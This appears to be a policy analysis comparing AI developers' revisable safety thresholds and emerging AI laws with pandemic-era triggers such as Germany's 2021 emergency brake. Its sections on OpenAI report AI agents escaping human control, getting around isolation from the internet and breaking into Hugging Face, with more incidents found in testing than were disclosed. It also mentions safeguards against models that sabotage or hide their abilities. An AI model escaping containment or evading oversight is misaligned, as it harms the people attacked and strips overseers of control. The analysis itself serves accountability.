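Anthropic's first footnote on competitors let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only where AI would help prevent the catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened the exception to cover any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate.

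In its 2025 framework, OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind was vaguer in its February 2025 framework, writing that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

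The best argument for these clauses is that if a rival has already released a model that helps novices make a known biological weapon, with no classifiers on it, a second unprotected model would add less danger than the first did. But the rival might withdraw its model or add protections a month later, leaving the second developer's model as the dangerous one. OpenAI's conditions guard against this better than Anthropic's old footnote did, because they require OpenAI to keep some protection in place and tell the public.

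Anthropic's current policy is actually firmer in this example. It promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections against known weapons whatever its rivals do. For AI that automates research, it must delay development or release in only two situations:

- It has such a model or will have one imminently, there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, and it cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained.
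- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, and Anthropic's own precautions are weaker than theirs.

Neither commitment applies if a careless rival is close behind. If a rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay anything in the meantime. The developer itself judges whether the conditions in all these clauses are met.

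### The AI research threshold

Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research more often than any of its other thresholds. It added the threshold in October 2024, because faster research could bring every other danger sooner. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate progress. If a model reached AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks of the model pursuing harmful goals and explaining how the company had reduced them.

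On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5. Two weeks later, in version 3.0, it removed AI R&D-4 and the duty to write an affirmative case. The only remaining research threshold would be reached when a model could compress two years of progress into one, measured against the average pace of 2018 to 2024.

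In the section of its February Risk Report on this danger, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

Readers also disagreed about what "two years of progress" meant, so Anthropic defined it in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April. The company would count the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold would also be met if the company observed or expected AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate they would without AI's help, with automation as a plausible cause.

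Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling each researcher's output. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, so a model's effective scale grows ninefold. At twice that rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year. If computing power only tripled, efficiency would have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of improvement in one.

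Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster researchers would have to work to triple research output without more computing power. Her simple model gives labour and computing power for experiments equal weight, so output grows with the square root of labour, and tripling it would take nine times the labour. She settled on roughly ten times because good ideas become harder to find as research speeds up, though she considered the estimate very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

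On 8 July, in version 3.4, Anthropic made the threshold harder to reach. Progress now had to be twice as fast as it would be without AI and also twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Suppose that best rate was 10 points a year on some scale, and that progress without AI would since have slowed to 6. A company advancing at 13 points a year would have crossed the April threshold but would need to reach 20 to cross the July one.

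Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of a runaway acceleration, and that there was less reason to expect one if AI merely kept progress steady. The argument makes sense for that purpose, but in the example, dangerous abilities would still arrive more than twice as fast as without AI, so everyone would have less time to prepare.

### The August report and METR's answer

On 14 August, Anthropic published its second Risk Report and rated the danger from automated research as low. Its models were writing a large majority of the code added to its products, and research was significantly faster. But the company did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, Benzinga reported. A doubling of speed is close to the April test, so Anthropic apparently thought it would have stayed below the threshold even without the July change in wording. It was less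 sure than before, because models had saturated its best tests, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

METR had unusually good access to check this, including private data and an unredacted version of Anthropic's Risk Report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, so Anthropic may have missed the crossing just a week after raising it.

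On the same day, METR reported from its own measurement that progress at Anthropic over the year to October 2026 had been about twice as fast as before. The measurement used an internal version of an index that combines many tests of AI ability. METR thought AI was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

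The public cannot check most of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had the right to redact the text and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers speed up. That may be true, and METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers who doubt that AI caused the acceleration cannot test that conclusion.

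Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it also had to describe the matter to investors. In its first amended prospectus, from early November, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment on 10 November, it declared that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. But a day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

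*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) pointed out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Anthropic's definition allows this, because either an expected or an observed doubling can meet the threshold. But Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that crosses the threshold. If no individual model has crossed it, the company could argue that this duty has not begun, even though it has told investors that the threshold is met.

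Declaring the threshold met committed Anthropic mostly to work it had already planned, such as better logs and security research. The consequences would probably have been much greater under version 2.2. A model that dramatically accelerated progress would have reached AI R&D-5, and Anthropic would then have had to show adequate safeguards, pause, or invoke its clause on competitors.

### The November pause

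On 30 November, twenty days after the declaration, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next generation of models anyway. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, had been planned to start in November and would now start in January at the earliest. Amodei said the delay of at least six weeks would give Anthropic time to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress.

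Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Some news reports treated the two decisions as one. The company also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on its successors, and it was moving more than 100 people into safety and security work.

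The evidence strongly suggests that Anthropic did this by choice, not because its policy required it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called the steps "voluntary and unilateral". The policy requires a delay only in the two situations involving competitors. Amodei wrote that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence that nobody else would soon have such a model. He also did not present the delay as a way to catch up with more careful rivals. Since April, the policy has also explicitly allowed Anthropic to pause in other cases.

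The pause in releases is slightly less clear-cut than the training delay. Anthropic has firmly committed to keeping its classifiers against known biological and chemical weapons at least as robust as the original ones. Releasing a new model that made them weaker than that would have broken the policy. But Amodei did not say this had happened, and he said no safety or security incident had caused the training delay.

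Anthropic had other reasons to act. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares had started trading that month, that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the first day of trading, and that a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The shares rose about 7 percent after the announcement. One morning's trading is limited evidence, but investors evidently did not think the delay would ruin the company.

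In June, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic supported a pause in AI development only if several well-resourced labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions. Amodei still considers a general pause unworkable and undesirable, so the company has not exactly contradicted itself. But the delay weakens its February argument for giving up unilateral pauses, because it shows that Anthropic thinks it can manage a short one. The company chose this delay freely and can end it whenever it likes, and nobody outside the company can say how good the classifiers must be before releases resume.

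### Did Anthropic move thresholds that seemed harmless to cross?

Mowshowitz predicted that a developer will change or ignore a threshold if crossing it seems harmless. Anthropic's main revisions are a test of this prediction. The table shows whether a model was close to each requirement when Anthropic revised it.

| Revision | Old requirement | New requirement | Was a model close? |
|---|---|---|---|
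| 2.0, October 2024 | Stronger safeguards for models that can replicate on their own | More testing of such models | Unclear |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Define ASL-4 tests by the time ASL-3 models are in development | Reconsider all thresholds when safeguards change | Yes, Opus 4 |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security excludes only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | It excludes all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Yes, Opus 4 |
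| 3.0, February 2026 | Pause if safeguards are inadequate | Follow company plans; delay only in two situations | Yes, for AI research |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Affirmative case for a model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | No such duty; threshold is a doubling of progress | Yes, Opus 4.6 |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New weapons: significant help to skilled teams, harm far beyond COVID-19 | Model replaces scarce experts, harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Probably |
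| 3.4, July 2026 | Progress twice as fast as it would be without AI | Also twice the best earlier rate | Yes |

The replication threshold and AI R&D-4 fit the prediction best. Anthropic dropped the stronger safeguards for replication because it had decided the ability was not dangerous enough to need them. It removed AI R&D-4 when it was struggling to show that its newest model fell below that threshold, and it considered the model's risk very low. But Anthropic did not ignore the danger, since it also published the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, which provided part of what an affirmative case would have.

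The May 2026 change is more mixed. Anthropic required a model to give weapon makers more help before it met the threshold, but also lowered how much harm the weapon had to be able to cause. Outsiders cannot tell which part had more effect without knowing what Anthropic's tests showed.

The declaration of 10 November goes against the prediction. Anthropic considered its current models fairly safe, and it could have revised the research threshold a fourth time that year. Instead, it announced that it had met the threshold, in a document where a false statement can have legal consequences. GovAI's point about incentives may explain this, since by November the company no longer risked a pause by admitting that it had crossed a threshold. The declaration supports the argument that milder consequences make developers more candid, but it does not show whether Anthropic would have been as candid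 under the old policy.

The prediction holds up moderately well. Anthropic repeatedly loosened requirements when a model was close to them, nearly always for a respectable technical reason. A developer learns most about a threshold as its models approach it, so honest corrections and convenient ones tend to come at the same time. Unlike California, which tied its higher limits in advance to a number of vaccine doses, Anthropic generally published its changes when they took effect.

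### "Retroactive" commitments

One possible remedy for gradual loosening is a "retroactive" commitment, under which an old rule keeps some force after the developer revises it. In a mild form, the developer would promise to report, for a year after each revision, whether its new models would have crossed the old threshold and what the old rule would have required.

After abolishing the AI R&D-4 threshold, for example, Anthropic would have had to state whether each new model could do an entry-level researcher's job. After the July revision, it would have had to answer under both definitions. Benzinga's account suggests that it more or less did so in August, which is some evidence that the reporting would not be very burdensome.

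A stronger version would keep the old rule in force for any model already in training when the developer changed the rule. Anthropic could still have excluded insiders from ASL-3 in May 2025, but the exclusion would have started with the model after Opus 4. Developers would then have much less reason to rewrite a rule days before it takes effect. California did the opposite when it applied its higher limits to past weeks so that counties could reopen sooner.

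The stronger form would also keep bad rules in force. If Anthropic was right that its first replication threshold did not warrant ASL-3, enforcing that threshold would have taken security staff away from more important work. A reasonable compromise is to require reports after every revision but delay only changes that loosen a safeguard or raise a threshold. A developer could repeal this commitment too, but it would have to do so openly and before making the revision it wanted.

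## What makes a trigger binding: agreements, laws and outside review

A developer can withdraw any promise it has made only to itself. Withdrawing is harder if it made the promise to others, and even harder if the promise is law. Germany tried both an agreement and a law within two months in the spring of 2021, using the same threshold of 100 new infections per 100,000 people over seven days.

### The March agreement

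On 3 March 2021, Chancellor Angela Merkel and the leaders of Germany's 16 states agreed on steps for reopening and on an "emergency brake" in case infections rose again. If the seven-day case rate in a state or region stayed above 100 for three days in a row, the stricter rules that had applied until 7 March would return. Members of a household could then meet only one other person, and any shops, museums, zoos and sports facilities that had reopened would have to close.

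The rate soon passed 100 in many places. On 22 March the leaders agreed to apply the brake rigorously, according to the German Federal Government's *Emergency brake to be rigorously applied*. Six days later Merkel complained in a television interview that "some states are doing it, others are not yet doing it". The state of Saarland planned to open leisure, sports and entertainment venues after Easter to anyone with a negative test, according to Medical Xpress' *Merkel urges errant German states to stick to virus plan* (2021).

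Part of the agreement was too loose for anyone to break. States had to return to the earlier rules, but the German Federal Government's *Meeting between Federal Chancellor Merkel and the Heads of Government* (2021) shows that Merkel had described curfews and other extra measures as examples, partly because they were a matter for the states. A state that went on reopening above 100 would have broken the agreement, but one that closed its shops without imposing a curfew could claim to have kept it.

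Neither state faced a penalty. A premier who closed shops would annoy local voters, but neighbouring states would share the benefit. DW's *German president approves national coronavirus rules* (2021) noted that reopening may have made some premiers more popular. Merkel could only plead with them. She had just apologised for a five-day Easter shutdown that she and the premiers had agreed on 22 March and cancelled two days later.

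### The April law

Merkel's government then asked parliament to put the brake into federal law. The Bundestag, the lower house, passed it on 21 April, and it came into force two days later. The table summarizes the main measures, based on the German Federal Government's *Nationwide emergency brake passed* (2021) and DW.

| Seven-day cases per 100,000 | Measures |
|---|---|
| Above 100 | One household may meet one other person; curfew from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m.; hotels, restaurants and leisure venues close; non-essential shops need appointments and negative tests |
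| Above 150 | Non-essential shops may only hand over goods ordered in advance |
| Above 165 | Schools and nurseries close, with possible exceptions for final-year classes and special schools |

The measures began on the second day after a district had been above the threshold for three days in a row. If a district was above 100 on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, its curfew started on Friday. The measures ended on the second day after five consecutive working days below 100, so a district that stayed below 100 from Monday to Friday was free of the curfew on Sunday. The longer wait to lift the measures kept a district from switching back and forth when its rate hovered around 100.

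The restrictions came directly from the statute, so no state or district had to decide anything. Local authorities still had to announce that the measures were coming, according to The Local, an English-language news site. This trigger was fully automatic, whereas California's health department could still keep a county in its tier after reviewing recent data.

German states could still be stricter, and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania kept rules that went beyond the federal ones. Parliament had therefore removed only the power to be more lenient than the threshold required. The governors of New York, Ohio and Colorado had been more lenient when they departed from their own thresholds.

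On the day the law came into force, about 351 of Germany's roughly 400 districts and cities had a case rate above 100. Some may not have come under the brake immediately, because it applied only after three days above the limit. Parliament's vote put the brake into effect after weeks of appeals to the premiers had failed. The national rate that day was 164, just below the level at which schools had to close.

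The government's summary did not explain why that level was 165. But the order of the thresholds was sensible. Restaurants closed at 100 and schools only at 165, whereas New York City had closed its schools while people could still eat indoors in restaurants.

### Objections to an automatic curfew

The association of German districts argued that the states could no longer respond flexibly to local conditions. Manuela Schwesig, the premier of Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, feared a "constant back and forth" of rules that would unsettle people. The five-day condition for lifting the brake partly addressed her concern, but a district could still close its restaurants, reopen them two weeks later and close them again.

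Nicolai Savaskan, who ran the health department in the Berlin district of Neukölln, called the seven-day case rate "quite unspecific" as a signal. Jacinda Ardern had rejected numerical thresholds in New Zealand partly because they gave too much power to one input, and the German law relied on only one. In a district of 80,000 people, 81 new cases in a week were enough to push the rate above 100 per 100,000. Even if 50 of the people infected worked at the same meat-packing plant, the whole district would have had a curfew, and no official could have exempted it. California's adjudication process at least gave counties a way to correct bad data.

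The German Patient Protection Foundation wanted the threshold to take account of vaccination among the elderly and the burden on hospitals. Others thought the law was too weak. The Green Party's health expert wanted it to apply from a rate of 50, and Hamburg's mayor criticized the government for moving the planned start of the curfew from 9 p.m. to 10 p.m.

The association of German towns and municipalities supported the law because it thought people would accept uniform rules more easily. Many people opposed it, and about 8,000 protested in Berlin on the day of the vote, by one police estimate. But under the law, residents could look up one number to find out which rules applied wherever they lived.

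### Did the law reduce infections?

The national case rate fell by nearly 80 percent, from 164 on 23 April to 35 on 1 June. In *Effectiveness of extended shutdown measures during the ´Bundesnotbremse´*, Schuppert, Polotzek and colleagues (2021) tried to find out how much of this drop was due to the brake. They calculated the average daily growth of infections for six age groups in each of the 16 states and compared three periods: 17 to 29 March, when cases were growing exponentially; 29 March to 24 April, when growth slowed; and 24 April to 14 May, under the new law.

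Infections fell steeply in the third period, and at a similar pace across the states. The change was much larger than the slowdown around Easter. In that earlier period, infections had grown more slowly in states with strict limits on private contacts than in states with moderate ones, but this difference disappeared once the federal rules applied everywhere. The exception was Hamburg, which had imposed strict contact limits and a curfew three weeks before the law. The researchers found no significant further change there after 24 April (p = 0.98).

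The Hamburg result fits the idea that the restrictions slowed the virus, since a city that already had them gained little from the law. But one city is weak evidence, and the study had no comparison group of places where the law did not apply. Vaccination was also speeding up at the time, though the researchers said infections also fell sharply among people aged 15 to 59, few of whom had yet benefited from vaccines. They doubted that warm weather explained the fall, because April and May were unusually cold.

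Not everyone agreed about the season's effect. The Local reported that the physicist Viola Priesemann expected it to change the virus's reproduction number by about 20 percent, and that infections also fell in Brandenburg, where people had not noticeably reduced their movements. A better test would have compared districts just above 100 with districts just below it, which were probably alike in most other ways. Schuppert and colleagues could not do this because they used data for whole states.

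The evidence for the curfew, the most disputed measure, is weaker still. De Haas, Götz and Heim (2022), in *Measuring the effect of COVID-19-related night curfews in a bundled intervention*, studied counties in the state of Hesse during the previous wave. All had the same restrictions, except that some also had to impose a night curfew. The curfews had at best a small effect on the growth of cases, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Although this finding comes from a different wave, it applies to curfews added to other measures, as Germany's April curfew was.

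The brake as a whole probably helped reduce infections, though nobody has shown by how much. The study supports strict and uniform contact limits more strongly than it supports any particular threshold.

### The expiry date and the Constitutional Court

Germany's emergency brake law expired on 30 June. A month earlier, Merkel said the government would probably not extend it because infections were low, but could bring it back if they rose, according to The Local's *Germany's emergency brake 'set to expire' in June amid low Covid figures*. Parliament had written the expiry date into the law, so the thresholds would lapse unless a majority voted to keep them. California's tiers had no end date until the state announced one in April 2021.

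Opponents had already gone to court, including several members of the business-friendly Free Democrats, among them the party's leader, Christian Lindner. One argument was that a self-executing law deprived people of legal protection because no official issued an order they could challenge. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Applications for a preliminary injunction against night curfews* (2021), the judges refused on 5 May to suspend the curfew while they considered the case, but cautioned that this did not mean the curfew was constitutional.

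The Federal Constitutional Court published its main decision on 30 November. Its *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding curfews and contact restrictions* (2021) explains that the measures seriously interfered with fundamental rights but were proportionate in an extremely dangerous situation. The judges accepted the self-executing design. They asked whether parliament had a sound enough basis for choosing 100 as the threshold, not whether it was the best possible one, and found that both the indicator and the number were within parliament's discretion.

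Two features of the trigger counted in the law's favour. The restrictions could last about two months at most, and they applied only where the rate was high. DW's *Federal COVID measures were legal* (2021) reported that, in a separate ruling, the court also upheld the temporary school closures, during which schools taught online.

The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil-liberties group that had brought one of the complaints, read the ruling as giving parliament wide latitude while confirming that curfews must meet strict requirements. The decision came five months after the last restrictions under the law had ended. It could guide the next emergency, and some premiers were already asking for the brake to return. But if the court had found the curfews unlawful, its ruling would have come too late for people who had spent the spring under them.

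### The rules that now apply to AI developers

AI developers' safety commitments have moved partway from an agreement like March's to a law like April's. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and bans misleading statements about whether they have done so. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

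California lets companies choose their own capability thresholds and safeguards, and gives public bodies some power to check them. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), the state took this approach because AI changes so quickly that a legislature could easily write a bad rule, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. The report lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the questions California still has to settle. This matters because a company can follow a vague framework without much effort.

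New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes the same approach. The legislature's original bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have been closer to the German law, although a court would have had to decide what was unreasonable. The governor and legislators removed it in the final negotiations.

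The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define risk tiers, decide in advance what level is acceptable, and hold back a model that exceeds it. They choose the tiers themselves, as in California, but must explain them to the European Commission's AI Office.

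The White House Accord of September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, has the least legal force. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a self-regulatory plan built on internal controls and independent audits. President Trump planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

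| Instrument | Does it set capability thresholds? | Must developers follow their own policies? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | No | Yes | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | No | Yes | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU Code of Practice | No, signatories set their own | Yes, if they sign | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
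| White House Accord | No | No legal duty | None |

The numerical thresholds in these laws, such as the amount of computing power used in training, determine which developers the laws cover. None of the four instruments specifies an AI ability at which every developer must add a particular safeguard.

A company with annual revenue of $50 billion earns $1 million about every ten minutes, so a $1 million fine under SB 53 would hardly affect its decision about when to release a model. Under the AI Act, the same company could owe up to $1.5 billion. Bad publicity and the cost of an investigation probably deter an American developer more than the SB 53 fine does.

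### Complaints that OpenAI broke its own rules

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards its framework required at that level. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities.

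OpenAI replied that a model needed these safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report published with the model, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The company had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

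OpenAI's staff may have always intended this reading. But OpenAI published the clarification together with the model that benefited from it, so nobody could check the reading against an earlier statement, made when the company had less to gain. A developer can loosen a threshold this way without changing the text of its policy. Under this reading, OpenAI also treated the model as below the threshold when it was unclear whether the model had reached it. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, required the stronger safeguards when the company could not tell whether Claude Opus 4 had reached a threshold.

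The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and no outcome of the complaint has become public.

The Midas Project made a second set of allegations in September, and these are easier to check. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. In it, the company committed to assigning each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the company then published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

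OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law. It also said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It had assessed all these models under that framework. But the Midas Project pointed out the framework has no category for loss of control, the risk that a model escapes human direction. OpenAI's agents had done roughly that in the July break-in at Hugging Face.

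This complaint is much stronger than the first because anyone can look for a tier in the published reports. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that under SB 53, companies choose their own rules and then have to "follow through". OpenAI could have written a framework without tiers.

### California's lawsuit

The break-in at Hugging Face led California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to open a formal investigation and subpoena OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company, alleging that it had misled the public about its safeguards, broken its own internal policies and ignored signs before the attack that its agents were escaping. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during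 testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

No court has yet tested these claims. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that experimental models had got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and said it was strengthening its safeguards. That month it also asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

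The complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both far older than any AI policy. Under the first, Bonta is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be only $400,000. It could be far higher if the court instead counted a violation for every customer OpenAI had misled. Bonta also wants the court to order the defendants to end the alleged practices and surrender any profits from them, which could cost the company much more.

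In November, several nonprofits used the same law to sue a wider group: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The title of the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) indicates that they are asking for a court order rather than money.

If either case succeeds, a voluntary promise may have some legal force. A company that tells the public it will take a precaution and then doesn't may have misled its customers, even if no AI law required the precaution. The same reasoning could apply to the White House Accord. Legal liability for broken promises would also give companies a reason to promise less.

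### What outside reviewers can see

A duty to follow a policy is weak if outsiders can't find out what happened. From January to April 2026, SB 53 was in force while Anthropic's classifiers were not running on its contractors' platforms. Whether this broke the law depends on the exact wording of Anthropic's framework, but nobody outside the company could have filed a complaint because they didn't know the classifiers were off.

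Under SB 53, developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator could therefore compare the two versions later, but ordinary readers have to trust the developer's description.

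METR has had better access, with Anthropic's consent. For METR's 2025 review of a report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, the company provided drafts with and without redactions. METR asked further questions and received unpublished evidence in writing and in conversation. METR (2025) concluded that the redactions were "justified on balance". The following spring, METR also saw the full report on Claude Opus 4.6, and its published review summarized Anthropic's argument and commented on what the company had removed (METR, 2026).

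These reviews can change a report as well as assess it. Anthropic and METR both revised their documents several times during the 2025 review. In 2026, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. It published both an original and an updated review because it expected Anthropic to amend the public report (METR, 2026). But METR cannot delay a release or demand a document, and in November Anthropic had the right to redact METR's assessment.

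California's attorney general can issue subpoenas and sue, but he alleged in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI had answered him with blog posts, other public information and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". If that is accurate, METR, a nonprofit with no legal powers, saw more of Anthropic's evidence than California initially got from OpenAI. A favourable review from METR is useful to a developer. A prosecutor can offer nothing similar, so a company's lawyers will usually advise it to hand over as little as the law allows. Johnson (2026) reported the accusation of obstruction in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* and had asked OpenAI for a response.

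The Accord's auditors might combine some of these advantages, but much depends on their instructions. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the six companies have agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The auditors will therefore start before the companies have settled the standards they will be audited against. That may be harmless, since auditors need time to learn how a company works. It is more worrying that each company hires its own auditor and could replace one that asked for too much.

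### A fixed threshold and a policy that its owner can rewrite

The German law and SB 53 are both binding, but only the German law prevented those bound by it from changing the threshold themselves. In April 2021 Saarland's premier could not raise the limit from 100 to 150 on the grounds that restaurants in Saarbrücken were losing money. Only parliament could do that, in a public vote. Under SB 53, a developer can change an inconvenient threshold without anyone's approval. If the change is significant, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and from then on the state enforces the new rule.

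According to Johnston, SB 53 lets a company adopt any plan it likes and change it "as needed", and requires only that the company not violate the plan or lie about it. Had the law been in force in May 2025, Anthropic could still have narrowed its security standard just before releasing Claude Opus 4, as long as it published the change and its reasons, which it did even without the law.

The duty still has some value because a developer can no longer quietly ignore a strict policy it has published. It must also publish its reasons for any revision, so critics and journalists can quote them. OpenAI could have avoided both of the Midas Project's complaints by amending its documents first, but it would then have had to announce, just before a release, that it was removing a safeguard or a risk category.

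Some companies would accept that embarrassment for an important product, but a state premier who disliked the German threshold had to apply it until parliament changed the number or the law expired.

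## Where the comparison between pandemics and AI holds and where it breaks

Germany's state premiers could not change the federal threshold, but most officials who set pandemic thresholds could change their own, and several did so when keeping them became painful. That record suggests an argument about AI:

1. Officials who set thresholds in advance often overrode or revised them under pressure.
2. AI developers face similar pressure.
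3. So AI developers' thresholds will probably give way too.

Several writers have compared the pandemic with AI, but none appears to have made this argument, so no published critics have tested it. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, came closest in spirit in 2020 in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*. If AI improves gradually, institutions should have time to learn from smaller problems, act on warning signs and agree that the danger is real. She argued that they had the same chances with COVID-19 and mostly wasted them. Western countries had at least a month's warning from China, for example, but most did not stock up on protective equipment. That failure is a reason to doubt institutions in general, but it is weak evidence about promises, because most of these governments had not promised to act on a warning.

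Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, use lockdowns to argue that regulators should act early, on incomplete evidence. If infections double every week, waiting two weeks means four times as many infections, while an unnecessary two-week lockdown loses two weeks of business. They also see advantages in open-ended standards over detailed rules. New Zealand's Cabinet used similar discretion to lock down after a single case, but a regulator can also use discretion to wait. Kolt and colleagues do not examine whether governments kept to triggers they had set in advance.

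China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) proposes fitting frontier safety policies into the system the country already uses for epidemics. It compares the design of the two systems, not how well either worked. But it does report that eight of the twenty companies that eventually signed the Seoul commitments had not published the safety framework they had promised.

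### How often did pandemic thresholds give way?

The well-known failures in New York, Ohio and Colorado cannot show how many thresholds held, but journalists made a broader count early in the pandemic. On 16 April 2020 the White House published criteria for reopening. Three weeks later, *AP analysis* (Smith, Forster and Cassidy, 2020) found that 17 states did not appear to meet one of the main criteria, a 14-day fall in new cases or infection rates. At least ten of the 17 had begun to reopen or were about to. *By Memorial Day, All States Will Have Partially Lifted Restrictions* (KFF Health News, 2020) reported that every state was due to have lifted some restrictions by the end of May, although only 16 had falling cases. The University of Maryland's *New Data Shows States Not Meeting Reopening Benchmarks* used a stricter standard of six criteria, drawn from the White House and two health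 agencies, and found that no state met them all.

These counts avoid picking only famous failures, but the governors had never promised to follow the White House guidelines, which were non-binding, and some states had their own plans. The counts therefore show that officials under economic pressure readily ignore someone else's advice, but they are weaker evidence about whether officials keep their own promises.

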